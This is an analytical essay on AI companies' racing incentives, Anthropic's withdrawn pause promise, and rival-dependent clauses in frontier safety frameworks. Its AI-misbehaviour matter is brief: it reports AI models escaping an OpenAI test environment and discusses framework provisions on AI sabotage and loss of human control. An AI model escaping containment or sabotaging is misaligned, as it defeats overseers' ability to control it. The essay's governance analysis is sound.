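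This makes it hard to tell from watching a race why the companies are racing. Two companies going at full speed may face so little risk that racing suits them both, or they may be in the middle region, each waiting for a reason to believe the other. An earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), quotes two chief executives whose remarks fit the second explanation. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Amodei agreed that this would be better but said an enforceable agreement was very hard to get.

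The middle region is (1 − *g*)β wide, so it is wider when a rival's progress harms a firm more. If β were zero, the region would disappear, and neither firm would need to guess what the other intended.

Faster safety progress lowers both cutoffs. Raising *g* from 0.5 to 0.75 would halve them to 0.5% and 1.5%, and racing would no longer be an equilibrium at a risk of 2%. Firms that plan to cooperate later may wait until neither wants to. In the example with a 2% risk, two level firms will pause only if they are less than about 4.5 units above the threshold, which means a pause of up to nine years. Beyond that distance they race forever, even in the pacing profile.

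### What memory adds

Because real companies remember broken promises, Fudenberg and Koh also study subgame perfect equilibria, in which strategies may depend on everything that has happened. Two firms can then agree to pace, with both racing forever if either breaks the agreement. But this does not make permanent pacing possible at lower risks, because each firm can still guarantee itself the racing payoff. Pacing has to be worth at least that much at every point, which gives the same lower cutoff as before.

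With memory, the firms can also strike bargains that are less safe than pacing. In part of the middle region, if the discount rate plus the hazard is less than α, they can take turns, with one racing while the other waits. Both earn more this way than they would by pacing, but they accept some risk of disaster. Because the firms cooperate to protect their profits, more cooperation between them need not mean less danger.

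Fudenberg and Koh also set an upper bound on the probability of disaster by any given date, for firms that start level on the threshold. Each firm can guarantee itself a minimum profit by racing. It may be able to guarantee itself more by pausing, because this lets its rival wait for safety too, and a rival that avoids disaster for its own sake protects both firms. Every equilibrium must give each firm at least the most it can guarantee itself, so disaster cannot be so likely that average profits fall below that amount.

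The bound applies only if *r* is greater than α and *g* is greater than one half, so it does not cover the worked example. It is also weak, because wherever racing is an equilibrium, a bound on every equilibrium cannot be lower than the risk from racing. It can be tighter only where the risk is high and a pause guarantees a firm more than racing does.

### Models that rivals cannot see

In the basic model, each firm sees the other's capability immediately. AI companies often use models internally before releasing them, so Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag, *L*, between developing a model and deploying it. A rival sees a model only when it is deployed. A firm can therefore secretly return to full speed for the whole lag before its rival notices, building a lead of (1 − *g*)*L*. If the rival responds by racing, the lead remains.

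Whatever the lag, firms cannot pace at low risk but can at high risk. In between, if the hazard always stays below the upper cutoff, they can pace only if the lag is no longer than a critical value. In the worked example, the formula gives a critical value of almost 16 years when the risk is 2% a year, but only about two and a half years when it is 1.2%. These periods are long because growth in the example is slow. If every yearly rate were ten times as high, the formula would give about 19 months and 3 months.

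A firm may therefore gain by letting outsiders see its unreleased models. Fudenberg and Koh suggest an embedded evaluator, such as the testing organisation METR, to track a company's internal research. The evaluator would shorten the lag, making secret racing less profitable and giving the rival a reason to keep pacing. This works only if both firms expect to pace. Racing by both firms remains a Nash equilibrium at every lag, even when the risk is high, because when the firms are level, neither can reduce the danger by slowing alone.

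This version of the model assumes that only deployed AI models are dangerous. The AI models that broke out of OpenAI's test environment in July 2026 are evidence against that assumption. If hidden AI models can also cause a disaster, a secret sprint adds danger before anyone can respond to it, and an evaluator has a use besides reassuring the rival.

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh study a harder kind of restraint, in which a firm that stops can never restart. The danger comes from developing the technology rather than using it, so it ends once both firms have stopped. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes past the point where the proportional gain in profit from a further step is smaller than the hazard it adds, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will see this and stop too. If news of a stop arrives too slowly, racing forever becomes an equilibrium,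 and it certainly ends in disaster. If news arrives faster, but still with a delay, both firms eventually stop, but they go past that point because each would rather stop second.

In that paper's model, each firm may also suspect that its rival is a type that will never stop. When trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At intermediate trust, the firms may stop immediately or race to disaster, and at high trust two rational firms are unlikely to race forever. More transparency does not always help, because at intermediate trust somewhat faster detection can remove the equilibrium in which both firms stop immediately. This happens because each firm loses less by waiting for the other to stop first. Still faster detection restores that equilibrium.

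### Which results survive other assumptions

The results on pacing are for two firms. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh note that their limit on how far firms go extends to any number of firms, but only if each firm sees immediately when another stops. In Gan's model, each lab chooses once, for the whole period, what share of its computing power to put into capability research. That share rises from 11% with two labs to 50% with three and the 95% maximum with four, and the chance of catastrophe rises from 53% to 75% and then 81%. Gan calculates these figures on the assumption that, if all labs choose the same share, the industry's total hazard doesn't depend on the number of labs. If each extra lab adds its own hazard instead, a lab's research share can fall as others join, but total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates. A two-firm model therefore probably makes pacing look easier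 than it would be among five firms.

The steady safety threshold is more doubtful, because safety progress takes people and computing power that firms could use elsewhere. In Gan's model, making safety research 25% more productive would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 63% if labs kept the same speed. But labs respond by raising their research share from 50% to 61%, so the chance falls only to 66%. Faster safety work still helps, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, but labs offset part of the benefit by speeding up.

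Safety progress might also depend on frontier progress, if researchers need to study the newest models. Slowing down would then make the threshold move more slowly too. If *g* fell from 0.5 to 0.25 in the worked example, the cutoffs would rise to 1.5% and 4.5%, and firms that could have paced at a risk of 1.2% would race. The claim that safety progress favours pacing is therefore more reliable than any particular cutoff.

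The coordination problem arises because a disaster ruins both firms. If it ruined only the firm that caused it, a firm could protect itself by slowing alone, and would depend much less on what its rival did. The model also assumes that all the danger comes from whichever firm is ahead. Fudenberg and Koh's finding that a lone pause helps only when the leader pauses depends on this assumption, which suits a danger that appears when anyone first reaches a certain capability, but not accidents that any careless developer could cause. Gan instead gives each lab its own share of the industry's hazard, so a lab that is level with its rivals still removes some danger by slowing.

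Profit may not be the main motive either. Cowen (2026), in *The correct model of AI CEO behavior*, uses Kevin Roose's reporting for a forthcoming book to argue that Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk each believe the others cannot be trusted with very powerful AI. On this account, each sincerely thinks the world would be best served if his own company won. In the model, a chief executive who regards a rival's progress as harmful in itself effectively has a higher β. If α is unchanged, this makes pacing possible at lower risks but does not make racing any less stable. Wanting to win for its own sake also raises α, which raises the level of risk at which racing stops being an equilibrium.

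The model fails if distrust is strong enough. In the model, a firm that falls behind still earns something, so a disaster always makes it worse off. A leader who thinks a rival's victory would be as bad as a disaster, like the most hostile teams in Armstrong and colleagues' race, has no such reason to hold back. The results on pacing therefore apply only to leaders who would rather lose than see a disaster, though those leaders may care about more than money.

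*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries, one six months behind the other, using numbers from a scenario rather than estimates. The follower initially gets 81% of its progress from ideas that spread from the leader. When the leader stops, that source shrinks as the gap closes, so the follower needs 12 months to catch up instead of six. Fudenberg and Koh's model leaves out this effect, because its follower can go at full speed whatever the leader does. But if the follower keeps racing, some rules that make the leader's own AI safer raise the risk for the world, because they slow the leader at a late stage, when the follower can catch up at high capability.

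If both countries pause, each needs time to respond if the other secretly restarts. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the time needed for a secret sprint to the frontier falls from 12 months at the start to less than six after two years. In Gan's main example, the countries can sustain the agreement only while the sprint would take at least 6.9 months, which holds for the first 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months, while doubling it makes cooperation impossible from the start. It remains an equilibrium throughout for both countries to race, as it does for the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's middle region. Fudenberg and Koh's result on hidden capabilities therefore also applies to states, but a detection delay that is short enough when a pause begins may be too long a year or two later.

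## Anthropic's promise to pause, and why it was withdrawn

Companies rarely write down what they expect of their rivals, but Anthropic has done so several times in its frontier safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. In 2023 it promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models, and hoped that rivals would adopt similar policies. In February 2026 it withdrew the promise, arguing that a pause could make the world less safe if rivals did not pause too.

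### The promise and its exceptions

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took its design from Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, and ARC Evals, the testing organisation now called METR. The first version, published in September 2023, set out a series of AI Safety Levels. If a model became able to help someone build a biological weapon, for example, Anthropic had to add stricter protections against misuse and theft. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes the commitment as a promise to pause both development and deployment if Anthropic couldn't add adequate protections before reaching the next level. Anthropic left level 4 and above largely undefined, so it had promised to wait for safeguards that nobody had specified.

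In a post announcing version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) listed four ways it had hoped the original policy would help. One was that staff would work faster on safeguards if a launch depended on them. The other three were predictions about outsiders: rivals would introduce similar policies, evidence that a model had crossed a threshold would persuade companies and governments to act, and governments would be ready to help by the time the hardest safeguards were required. Anthropic wrote this account two and a half years later, so it may be tidier than what people there thought in 2023.

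Anthropic calls the reaction it hopes for from rivals a "race to the top". Amodei (2026) explains how he thinks it works in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. If he is right, restraint by one company leads others to show restraint, and displacement is negative.

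The 2023 policy also had an exception for reckless actors. If, for instance, a rogue state were scaling up AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, Anthropic could imagine loosening its restrictions substantially, in consultation with governments. Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) widened the exception in a footnote to cover any other frontier developer that passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic might then lower its own requirements, because it would add little to the risk. It would also acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

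A passage like this is a rival clause, which lets a company change its safeguards because of what another developer has done. In the footnote, Anthropic takes the rival's recklessness as given. It does not consider whether the rival might become more careful if Anthropic kept its safeguards, or whether other companies might lower theirs if Anthropic lowered its own. Anthropic's changelog entries for versions 2.1 and 2.2 record no change to the footnote.

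Few readers would have noticed it, because the company described the policy much more firmly elsewhere. Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) said the company was keeping its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. The summaries that open Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) repeat the commitment for models capable of causing catastrophic harm.

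### Plans for one company, recommendations for all

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* took effect on 24 February 2026. It separates the steps the company plans to take regardless of what its rivals do from those it thinks every frontier developer should take. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the industry-wide recommendations unilaterally.

| Danger | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for all frontier developers |
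|---|---|---|
| AI helps people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons | Keep or improve its current filters, access controls and testing. It expects to meet the industry standard | Make a strong argument that use or theft of the model won't make catastrophe significantly more likely |
| AI helps expert teams make weapons far worse than past catastrophes | Apply similar protections to more uses, and advise policymakers | Make the same argument, but against well-resourced attackers too |
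| AI systems with access to sensitive assets commit sabotage | Report on its models and how it monitors them. It expects to meet the industry standard | Make a strong argument that AI systems won't carry out sabotage that substantially raises the odds of a later catastrophe |
| AI automates or dramatically speeds up research, including AI research | Pursue ambitious security projects, log all critical development work, test its models' alignment and publish reviewed reports. It gives no guarantee of safety | Make strong arguments that cover states, malicious insiders (including the chief executive) and the AI's own goals |

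The recommended level of security also depends on rivals. Developers should protect their models against the strongest plausible attackers outside a credible safety regime, but companies inside it need not guard against each other. Each company that joins therefore makes the standard a little easier for the others to meet.

Two kinds of document took over much of the old promise's role. Anthropic sets public goals in a Frontier Safety Roadmap and grades its own progress, but the goals aren't binding. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that in October 2026, almost three months early, the company finished an automated system for finding ways around its biological weapons filters. Anthropic also publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, in which it assesses the danger from its models and explains whether the benefits justify it.

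Anthropic may justify going ahead partly by saying that its models add little to the danger other companies' models already pose. If it does so while judging the industry's overall risk to be high, it must compare its models and safeguards with those of competitors and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company's public mission, must both approve the report. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says the company's founders and employees can together overrule the trust, which may make this check weaker than it looks.

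### When Anthropic would still delay

Anthropic retained some promises to delay in Appendix A, "Commitments Related to Competitors", but made them depend on its competitors. The two commitments there that can require a delay apply only to a "highly capable" model, which in version 3.0 meant one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one year.

If Anthropic has such a model, or will imminently have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development and deployment until it has that argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead. If competitors keep advancing, a company six months ahead could resume in less than six months, because its lead would stop being significant before it disappeared.

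If instead some competitors have highly capable models or soon will, Anthropic must delay only when it has strong evidence that all of them can make strong arguments that catastrophic risk is contained. It will then wait until its precautions match or exceed theirs.

The remaining commitment covers individual safeguards. If a competitor adopts one that is significantly better than Anthropic's, and Anthropic could match it at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to do so, but won't necessarily delay anything.

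| What Anthropic knows about competitors | Must it delay a highly capable model? |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that none will have one soon | Yes, until it can argue that the risk is contained or its lead is no longer significant |
| Strong evidence that all who have one, or soon will, are safe | Yes, until it matches their precautions |
| One of them lacks strong safety measures | No |
| The evidence is unclear | No |

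Versions 2.0 to 2.2 applied the safeguards unless a rival was reckless, whereas version 3.0 requires Anthropic to delay only if it has good evidence that its rivals are either far behind or careful. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell and will have to use its judgement.

Anthropic's duty to delay while in the lead resembles the leader's pause in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Under Appendix A, though, the duty can end when a careless rival catches up, whereas two firms pacing in the model would begin to slow down together at that point. Competitors at the frontier can also make Anthropic wait, but only if all of them show that their own work is safe.

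Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective from 8 July, keeps the same three commitments word for word. In April, Anthropic had added a passage saying that it might also pause in other circumstances, and would "strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer. In its log of updates, Anthropic (2026) called this a clarification, because it had always been free to pause. A rival can't plan around an optional pause as it could around a required one.

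The definition of "highly capable", which determines when any duty to delay begins, has changed more. Under version 3.4, a model is highly capable if it crosses the policy's threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic considers that threshold met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if it observes or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress that is plausibly related to automation. In July, it also decided that the threshold would not be met if AI tools only kept progress steady while other sources of progress slowed, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without the tools.

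*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a filing of 10 November 2026 in which Anthropic says that it has met the threshold on the basis of "what we expect from future models" and that it is evaluating the implications. A day earlier, the company had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. Even if Anthropic soon has a highly capable model, Appendix A requires a delay only if the evidence about competitors is good enough. Anthropic held back its latest frontier model for six weeks at the end of that month (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*), but it could do so without relying on the appendix.

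Outsiders can't easily tell when the conditions hold. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), evaluators with access to private data found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold by 15 July. Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra interpreted METR's findings as showing that Anthropic had crossed it. Anthropic redacted some of the forecasts that would help settle the question because they could speed up other developers.

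### Does the least careful developer set the pace?

Anthropic's case against pausing alone begins with the claim that the danger to society depends on what every developer does. If one developer pauses to add safeguards, Anthropic argues, others may keep training and deploying models without strong ones. The developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research and advance the public benefit. The world could end up less safe than if nobody had paused.

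It is hard to dispute that danger depends on several developers. The claims about what other developers would do, and what the careful developer would lose, are empirical. In version 3.0, Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it describes "has not yet arisen", but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

One lab's halt does not make the world less safe if its rivals simply carry on as before. In the earlier example of Labs A and B, with yearly risks of 1% and 3%, A's halt backfires if B takes over more than a third of A's work. It could also backfire if B became more dangerous without A's research and example. But if B took over none of A's work, B's risk would have to rise from 3% to above 4% without A at the frontier for the halt to backfire.

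Anthropic gave no estimate of either effect. The evidence in its February announcement concerns other obstacles. Anthropic couldn't tell clearly from its tests whether its models had crossed a threshold. The models passed most quick tests of biology knowledge, so Anthropic couldn't argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't establish that it was high. Anthropic also supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous too, and more powerful models arrive before such studies finish. A company that can't show that its own model is dangerous will struggle to persuade rivals to stop.

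Anthropic also pointed out that governments had moved slowly and increasingly favoured competitiveness over safety. It said the safeguards for higher levels might be impossible for one company to build, and cited a RAND report on protecting models from theft. The report describes security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies. This is good evidence that a pause could last a long time and that governments might not make rivals join it. It doesn't show whether rivals would speed up or how much influence Anthropic would lose.

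Amodei's November essay slightly weakens the argument about influence. He writes that the race to the top works best for the leading company but still works to some extent for others. A pause might therefore reduce Anthropic's influence without ending it. Staff could also keep studying existing models, though those models would gradually fall behind the newest ones.

The argument is strongest when the company that pauses isn't ahead, because in Fudenberg and Koh's model its pause would not reduce the danger. The argument is weaker for accidents that any developer could cause. Appendix A requires Anthropic to wait even without evidence that its competitors are safe, but only when Anthropic is ahead.

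Rivals may also carry on because each expects the others to. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* notes that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested that no company could slow down without regulators. In January, DeepMind's Demis Hassabis had expressed interest in a joint pause. If other companies shared that interest, Anthropic could have been right that rivals would continue, but saying so could also have made them more likely to continue.

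### A brake or a target

Some outsiders saw the promise to pause as the whole value of the policy. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a post on a personal blog, compares the promise to a brake and treats the rest of the 2023 document as a description of process. The Star's *Anthropic drops hallmark safety pledge in race with AI peers* (2026) calls the withdrawal one of the industry's most dramatic policy shifts. Employees also had reason to read the promise as binding, since three successive versions of the policy opened with it. Amodei writes that many recruits joined because Anthropic was known for some responsible practice, and any who joined because of the promise to pause saw the company withdraw it after they arrived.

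According to the same blog post, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that unilateral commitments no longer made sense if competitors were pressing ahead. But competitors were also pressing ahead in 2023, and a promise to pause matters most when keeping it means falling behind. Semafor quotes a board member who preferred flexibility to "tying [ourselves] to the mast", an allusion to Odysseus, who had his crew bind him so that he couldn't steer towards the Sirens, knowing he would want to be untied.

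The withdrawal also gives rivals less reason to rely on Anthropic's later promises, including the conditional offer of June 2026, because Anthropic dropped this one under competitive pressure.

Anthropic replies that keeping the old promise would have been worse. It could have defined the undefined safety levels loosely enough to be sure of complying, but this would have defeated the purpose of the policy. It preferred to admit the problem before its models reached those levels. This is better than breaking the promise when it came due. Rivals who had read the RAND report might already have doubted that Anthropic would accept a pause lasting years. An internal deadline can also be useful without being absolute. Anthropic credits the old policy with pushing it to build the filters against biological and chemical weapons that it activated in May 2025, at what it considered a reasonable cost.

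That is a good argument against an open-ended promise to wait for safeguards that may be impossible, but a less persuasive reason to drop every unconditional promise to delay. Anthropic still expects to meet its own industry-wide standard on basic chemical and biological weapons and on sabotage by AI systems. It could have promised to delay any model that failed the standard in either area, and if its expectations are right, that promise would rarely require a delay. It could also have promised a pause of fixed length, which would have limited how far it could fall behind.

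In his November essay, Amodei calls a pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable, but adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible. He doesn't make this depend on what rivals do, but Anthropic alone would judge whether building AI safely was impossible.

### What rivals copied

Anthropic says it was partly right that other companies would imitate its policy. According to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of its announcement. OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework in December 2023, three months after Anthropic's policy, and Google DeepMind published its framework in May 2024, eight months after it. OpenAI's first version also said that OpenAI would not develop a model further if the danger remained "critical" after safeguards. Anthropic adds that some companies have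 introduced filters like its own against biological weapons.

The order of events is consistent with imitation but doesn't prove it, because rivals had other reasons to write such policies. The design came from Christiano and ARC Evals, who could have offered it to any company, and the British government asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023. Amodei's story about recruits describes a more direct cause, but he is the only witness to it and has an interest in it being true.

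The widest adoption of a promise to stop came through the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies, including Zhipu AI from China, signed around a summit in Seoul in May 2024. They agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below them. Each company chose its own thresholds, and the British and South Korean governments brokered the agreement, so Anthropic was not solely responsible for the promise's spread. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* still lists the Seoul commitments alongside the company's scaling policy, although the current policy no longer contains an unconditional promise to stop.

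California, New York and the European Union now expect frontier developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks, and GovAI and Anthropic both think the voluntary policies influenced those rules. But publishing a framework demands much less of a company than halting a training run, so we can infer little about whether companies would copy a pause from the evidence that they copy each other's documents and filters. Anthropic never invoked its promise to stop a training run before withdrawing it, so rivals had no pause to copy or exploit.

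Companies can also copy each other's exceptions to safety commitments. In April 2025, six months after Anthropic added its footnote about reckless rivals, OpenAI added a clause about rivals to its own framework.

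## Safety policies that move when a rival moves

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows the company to weaken its safeguards if another frontier developer has a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. The clause covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. In each area, OpenAI rates a model "high" if it significantly increases an existing danger and "critical" if it creates a new kind of danger. OpenAI may relax its safeguards only in the area where the rival's are lacking, so a rival's poorly protected hacking model would not justify weaker protection against biological weapons. OpenAI must also meet four conditions.

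| Condition | What someone would need to know | Who judges |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI has rigorously confirmed that the rival has such a model without comparable safeguards | How capable the rival's model is and what protects it | OpenAI |
| OpenAI publicly acknowledges the change | Whether OpenAI has weakened a requirement | Anyone can see an announcement, but only OpenAI knows whether one is due |
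| The change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm | How many people would misuse the rival's model anyway | OpenAI |
| OpenAI's safeguards stay more protective than the rival's | How well both companies' safeguards work | OpenAI, which must share information to support its claim |

The summary in OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) mentions only a rival that releases a dangerous system, but the full clause also covers a rival that develops one. Development would be much harder to confirm than release, because OpenAI would need to know how another company protects a model it hasn't released.

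### Who would decide, and whether anyone has

Under the framework, a Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI staff makes recommendations, and the chief executive or someone he designates decides. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can decide without consulting the group. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. OpenAI can consult outside experts but doesn't have to.

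It is disputed how many specialists OpenAI still has for this work. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relays a Financial Times report that the company disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, which OpenAI denies. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, describes a pilot in which METR, Apollo Research and two other organisations evaluate its safeguards and monitoring. These organisations could check OpenAI's side of a comparison with a rival, but checking the rival's side would require similar access to the rival.

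Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism as soon as OpenAI published it. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* is more favourable. Its author thinks a promise to announce the change and share evidence is better than no promise, and that the clause could make it easier for OpenAI to admit that its safeguards are inadequate. But the author does not trust OpenAI to stay more protective than a careless rival, and expects the leadership to prevail over the advisory group and the board.

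The clause still appears to be in force. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate policy for complying with Californian and European law, and said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. In August it promised to revise the framework, but on 1 September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), which rated Astra as the company's first "critical" model, still linked to the April 2025 version.

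There is no sign that OpenAI has used the clause. The clause requires an announcement, so the absence of one is fairly good evidence that OpenAI hasn't used it. In August and September OpenAI tightened its safeguards, and it justified releasing Astra by citing the strength of its own protections, without mentioning those of its rivals.

A rival's carelessness can also affect OpenAI's decisions even without the clause. Whenever the advisory group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, OpenAI has it consider the danger that other companies' models already pose, along with any public evidence of how well those companies protect them. Another company's careless release could therefore make OpenAI's existing safeguards look sufficient. OpenAI would not have lowered any formal requirement, so it would not have to announce a change, although it promises to publish its reasons for major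 releases.

### How other companies count their rivals

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, and Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* also take other developers into account, but in different ways.

| Policy | How another developer's conduct matters | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | If a rival's dangerous model lacks comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own but must stay above the rival | The chief executive or someone he designates |
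| Google, on misuse | If similar public models have few safeguards, Google's release probably adds little risk | An internal governance function |
| Google, on theft of models | Google may accept less protection than it recommends, for example if it matches or exceeds the protection of similar models | An internal governance function |
| Meta | One test for the highest risk rating is whether releasing the model could "uniquely enable" a route to catastrophe | The Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk |

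OpenAI's clause is the most demanding of these. Google only has to match its rivals' protection against theft, and its passages on rivals don't require it to announce when it relies on them. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter analysis, finds that the framework relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

Meta's test has a narrower effect. If a rival's public model already enables the same attack, Meta's model doesn't uniquely enable it and may be rated high instead of critical. Meta would still need safeguards before release, because a model is rated high if it could contribute substantially to a catastrophe, whether or not others could too. Meta also says it may re-evaluate safeguards as industry practices evolve, which could make them stronger or weaker. Microsoft similarly expects to revise its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026)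 significantly and to adopt best practice as it matures.

All three companies in the table assess a model's danger against a world without today's AI. OpenAI's test for biological weapons, for example, measures how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021. A rival that releases a similar model first can therefore affect how much protection a company's model needs, but can't make that model count as harmless.

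### Marginal risk

These passages rest on the idea of marginal risk, which is the danger in the world if a company releases a model minus the danger if it doesn't. If a would-be attacker can get the same help from another company, refusing him prevents little harm. Strict safeguards also slow or block legitimate work. OpenAI warned in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra's safety checks would sometimes interrupt defensive cybersecurity and even tasks unrelated to security. A company that adopts strict safeguards when its rival does not may lose customers without making anyone much safer.

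The reasoning works best for misuse, where one model can replace another. It works less well for accidents, because a rival's model escaping its developer's control does not make OpenAI's model any less likely to escape. Google's policy reflects this difference by listing other companies' safeguards as a factor in judging misuse, but not in judging whether Google's own models might undermine human control. OpenAI's clause could apply to safeguards against misuse or accidents, though the condition about overall risk should rule out most cases involving accidents.

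Marginal risk can also make a shared danger look like nobody's responsibility. Suppose two companies offer equally capable models with no safeguards, and 100 attackers would use either one. If either company withdraws its model, all 100 use the other. Each company can correctly calculate that its own model adds no risk, but if both withdrew, all 100 attackers would lose the models' help. The calculation is a poor guide to policy because each company treats the other's conduct as fixed. Withdrawing would have a much larger effect if it led the other company to withdraw too, or if the two could agree to act together.

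### When several companies hold the same clause

Suppose company A's safeguards stop 90% of attempted misuse, company B's stop 70% and company C's stop 40%. Each company may lower its safeguards as long as it stays at least 5 percentage points above its least protective rival. A and B can both drop to 45%, but C cannot go below 40% because neither rival is less protective. These figures are illustrative, since no single score captures how good a company's safeguards are.

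Whether this makes the world more dangerous depends on how attackers choose a model. The next table covers 300 attempts. Some attackers always choose the weakest product, and the rest spread evenly across the three companies.

| Share of attackers who seek out the weakest product | Attempts that succeed at 90, 70 and 40 | Attempts that succeed at 45, 45 and 40 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 170 |
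| Half | 140 | 175 |
| All | 180 | 180 |

A and B's safeguards make a difference unless every attacker goes to C. If half do, relaxing the safeguards lets 35 more attempts succeed, an increase of a quarter. OpenAI's condition about overall risk should therefore rule out relaxing them unless nearly all attackers switch, and a company would need good evidence of such a switch before relying on the clause.

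The clause also makes A's and B's safeguards depend on C's. Because A and B must stay more protective than C, they may drop to 25% if C drops to 20%, but they have to return to at least 65% if C improves to 60%. A lax newcomer with few customers could in principle lower the standard for the whole industry.

C might be less willing to cut its safeguards if it expected A and B to follow, because it would then win fewer customers from them. Similarly, the threat of a matching response can sustain restraint in Abraham and colleagues' repeated game. But OpenAI has said only that it may adjust its requirements, so C could not be sure of a response.

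The requirement to stay more protective also limits how far standards can fall, because two companies can't both be more protective than each other. But this works only if they compare themselves accurately. Suppose A and C each judge their own safeguards correctly but underrate the other's by 10 points. A sees C's 40% as 30% and drops to 35%. C sees this as 25% and drops to 30%, and then A drops to 25%. Standards keep falling because the error is larger than the 5-point margin. Such an error is plausible because companies keep some details of their safeguards secret and OpenAI's ordinary reviews rely on public evidence about other companies' protections. The condition about overall risk could still stop the fall if OpenAI applied it strictly.

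A clause could instead raise standards by requiring each company to come within 10 points of its most protective rival. B and C would then rise to 80%, and A would stay at 90%. A could then improve its safeguards without losing as many customers to laxer rivals. However, C would rise only if it agreed to the clause, whereas A and B can lower their safeguards in response to C even if C has no safety policy.

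In Appendix A of its policy, Anthropic makes a weak commitment to follow rivals, promising to try to match their better safeguards when those cost no more than its own. Companies also copy rivals' good practices without committing to do so. OpenAI notes that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's, and that Meta's earlier framework informed OpenAI's criteria for choosing which dangers to track. However, a company can adopt a rival's reporting format without matching the strength of its safeguards.

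### Attackers who change models

People who misuse AI also respond to safeguards. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around its cyber protections, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker whom Astra refuses may turn to an older model, a competitor's product or an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Developers can't withdraw copies of open-weight models that people already have, and users can remove the safeguards.

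In November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI. The attackers used cheap open models and illicitly resold access to other models. This shows that attackers have alternatives, but not that they turned to them because of safeguards, since some may have chosen open models for their price.

Unlike an attacker who moves to another developer's model, one who buys resold access avoids identity checks but can still be refused by the original model and monitored by its developer. Safeguards built into the model are therefore harder to avoid this way than account restrictions.

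On the pessimistic view, safeguards on the best-known products mostly inconvenience honest users, while determined attackers go elsewhere. The safeguards may even make attackers harder to catch. A company can watch for suspicious activity on its own service, ban accounts and alert the police, but it can't see someone running an open-weight model on their own computer.

The argument for keeping the safeguards is that some attackers will give up rather than switch models, and others will end up with a less capable model. Suppose safeguards turn away 100 attackers, and 60 of them move to a model that makes them half as likely to succeed. Displacement is 60% if we count attackers but 30% if we count harm, so the safeguards still prevent 70% of the harm. If 95 moved and were just as likely to succeed, the safeguards would prevent only 5%. We therefore need to estimate both how many attackers switch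 and how likely they are to succeed afterwards.

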